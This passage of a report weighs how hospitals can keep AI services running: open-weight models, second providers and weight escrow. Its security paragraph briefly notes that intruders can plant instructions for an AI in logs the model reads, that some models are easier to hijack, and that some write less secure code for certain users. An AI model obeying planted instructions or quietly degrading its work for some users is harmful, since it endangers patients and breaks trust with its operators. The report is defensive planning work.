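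An open-weight model gives the hospital the most control. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), so they can't withdraw them later. Many companies host such models, so the hospital doesn't have to own the chips. Open-weight models are good enough for many everyday tasks, but running one raises legal and governance questions that a hosted service doesn't, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026). The hospital would also have to provide the operators, monitoring and updates.

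Security is the main drawback of an open-weight model for a hospital under attack. Many of the most popular ones are Chinese, and the Manhattan Institute reports that independent tests found them much easier to hijack than American models. The hospital would use the model to read logs, where intruders can often insert text, including instructions meant for an AI. Some of the Chinese models also write less secure code for certain users, a serious fault if the hospital needs the model to repair its software. And if the hospital kept the model on its ordinary network, the intruders might lock it along with the patient records.

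The Manhattan Institute proposes that American labs release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests, in return for legal protection when they cooperate on security. If the labs agreed, hospitals could run a recent American model without an escrow agent. But attackers could run it too, and nobody could recall it if the tests had missed a risk.

For most hospitals, a second live provider is the best first purchase, because it works in more situations than the escrowed standby and is much easier to set up. A small open-weight model on a separate network could then keep the most urgent work going if both providers stopped. Escrow makes more sense for a customer that depends on a model it can't replace, such as one a small supplier trained for a particular medical task. That supplier is more likely to fail than Anthropic or OpenAI, its model may run on only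 a few chips, and it may be willing to deposit the weights to win the contract.
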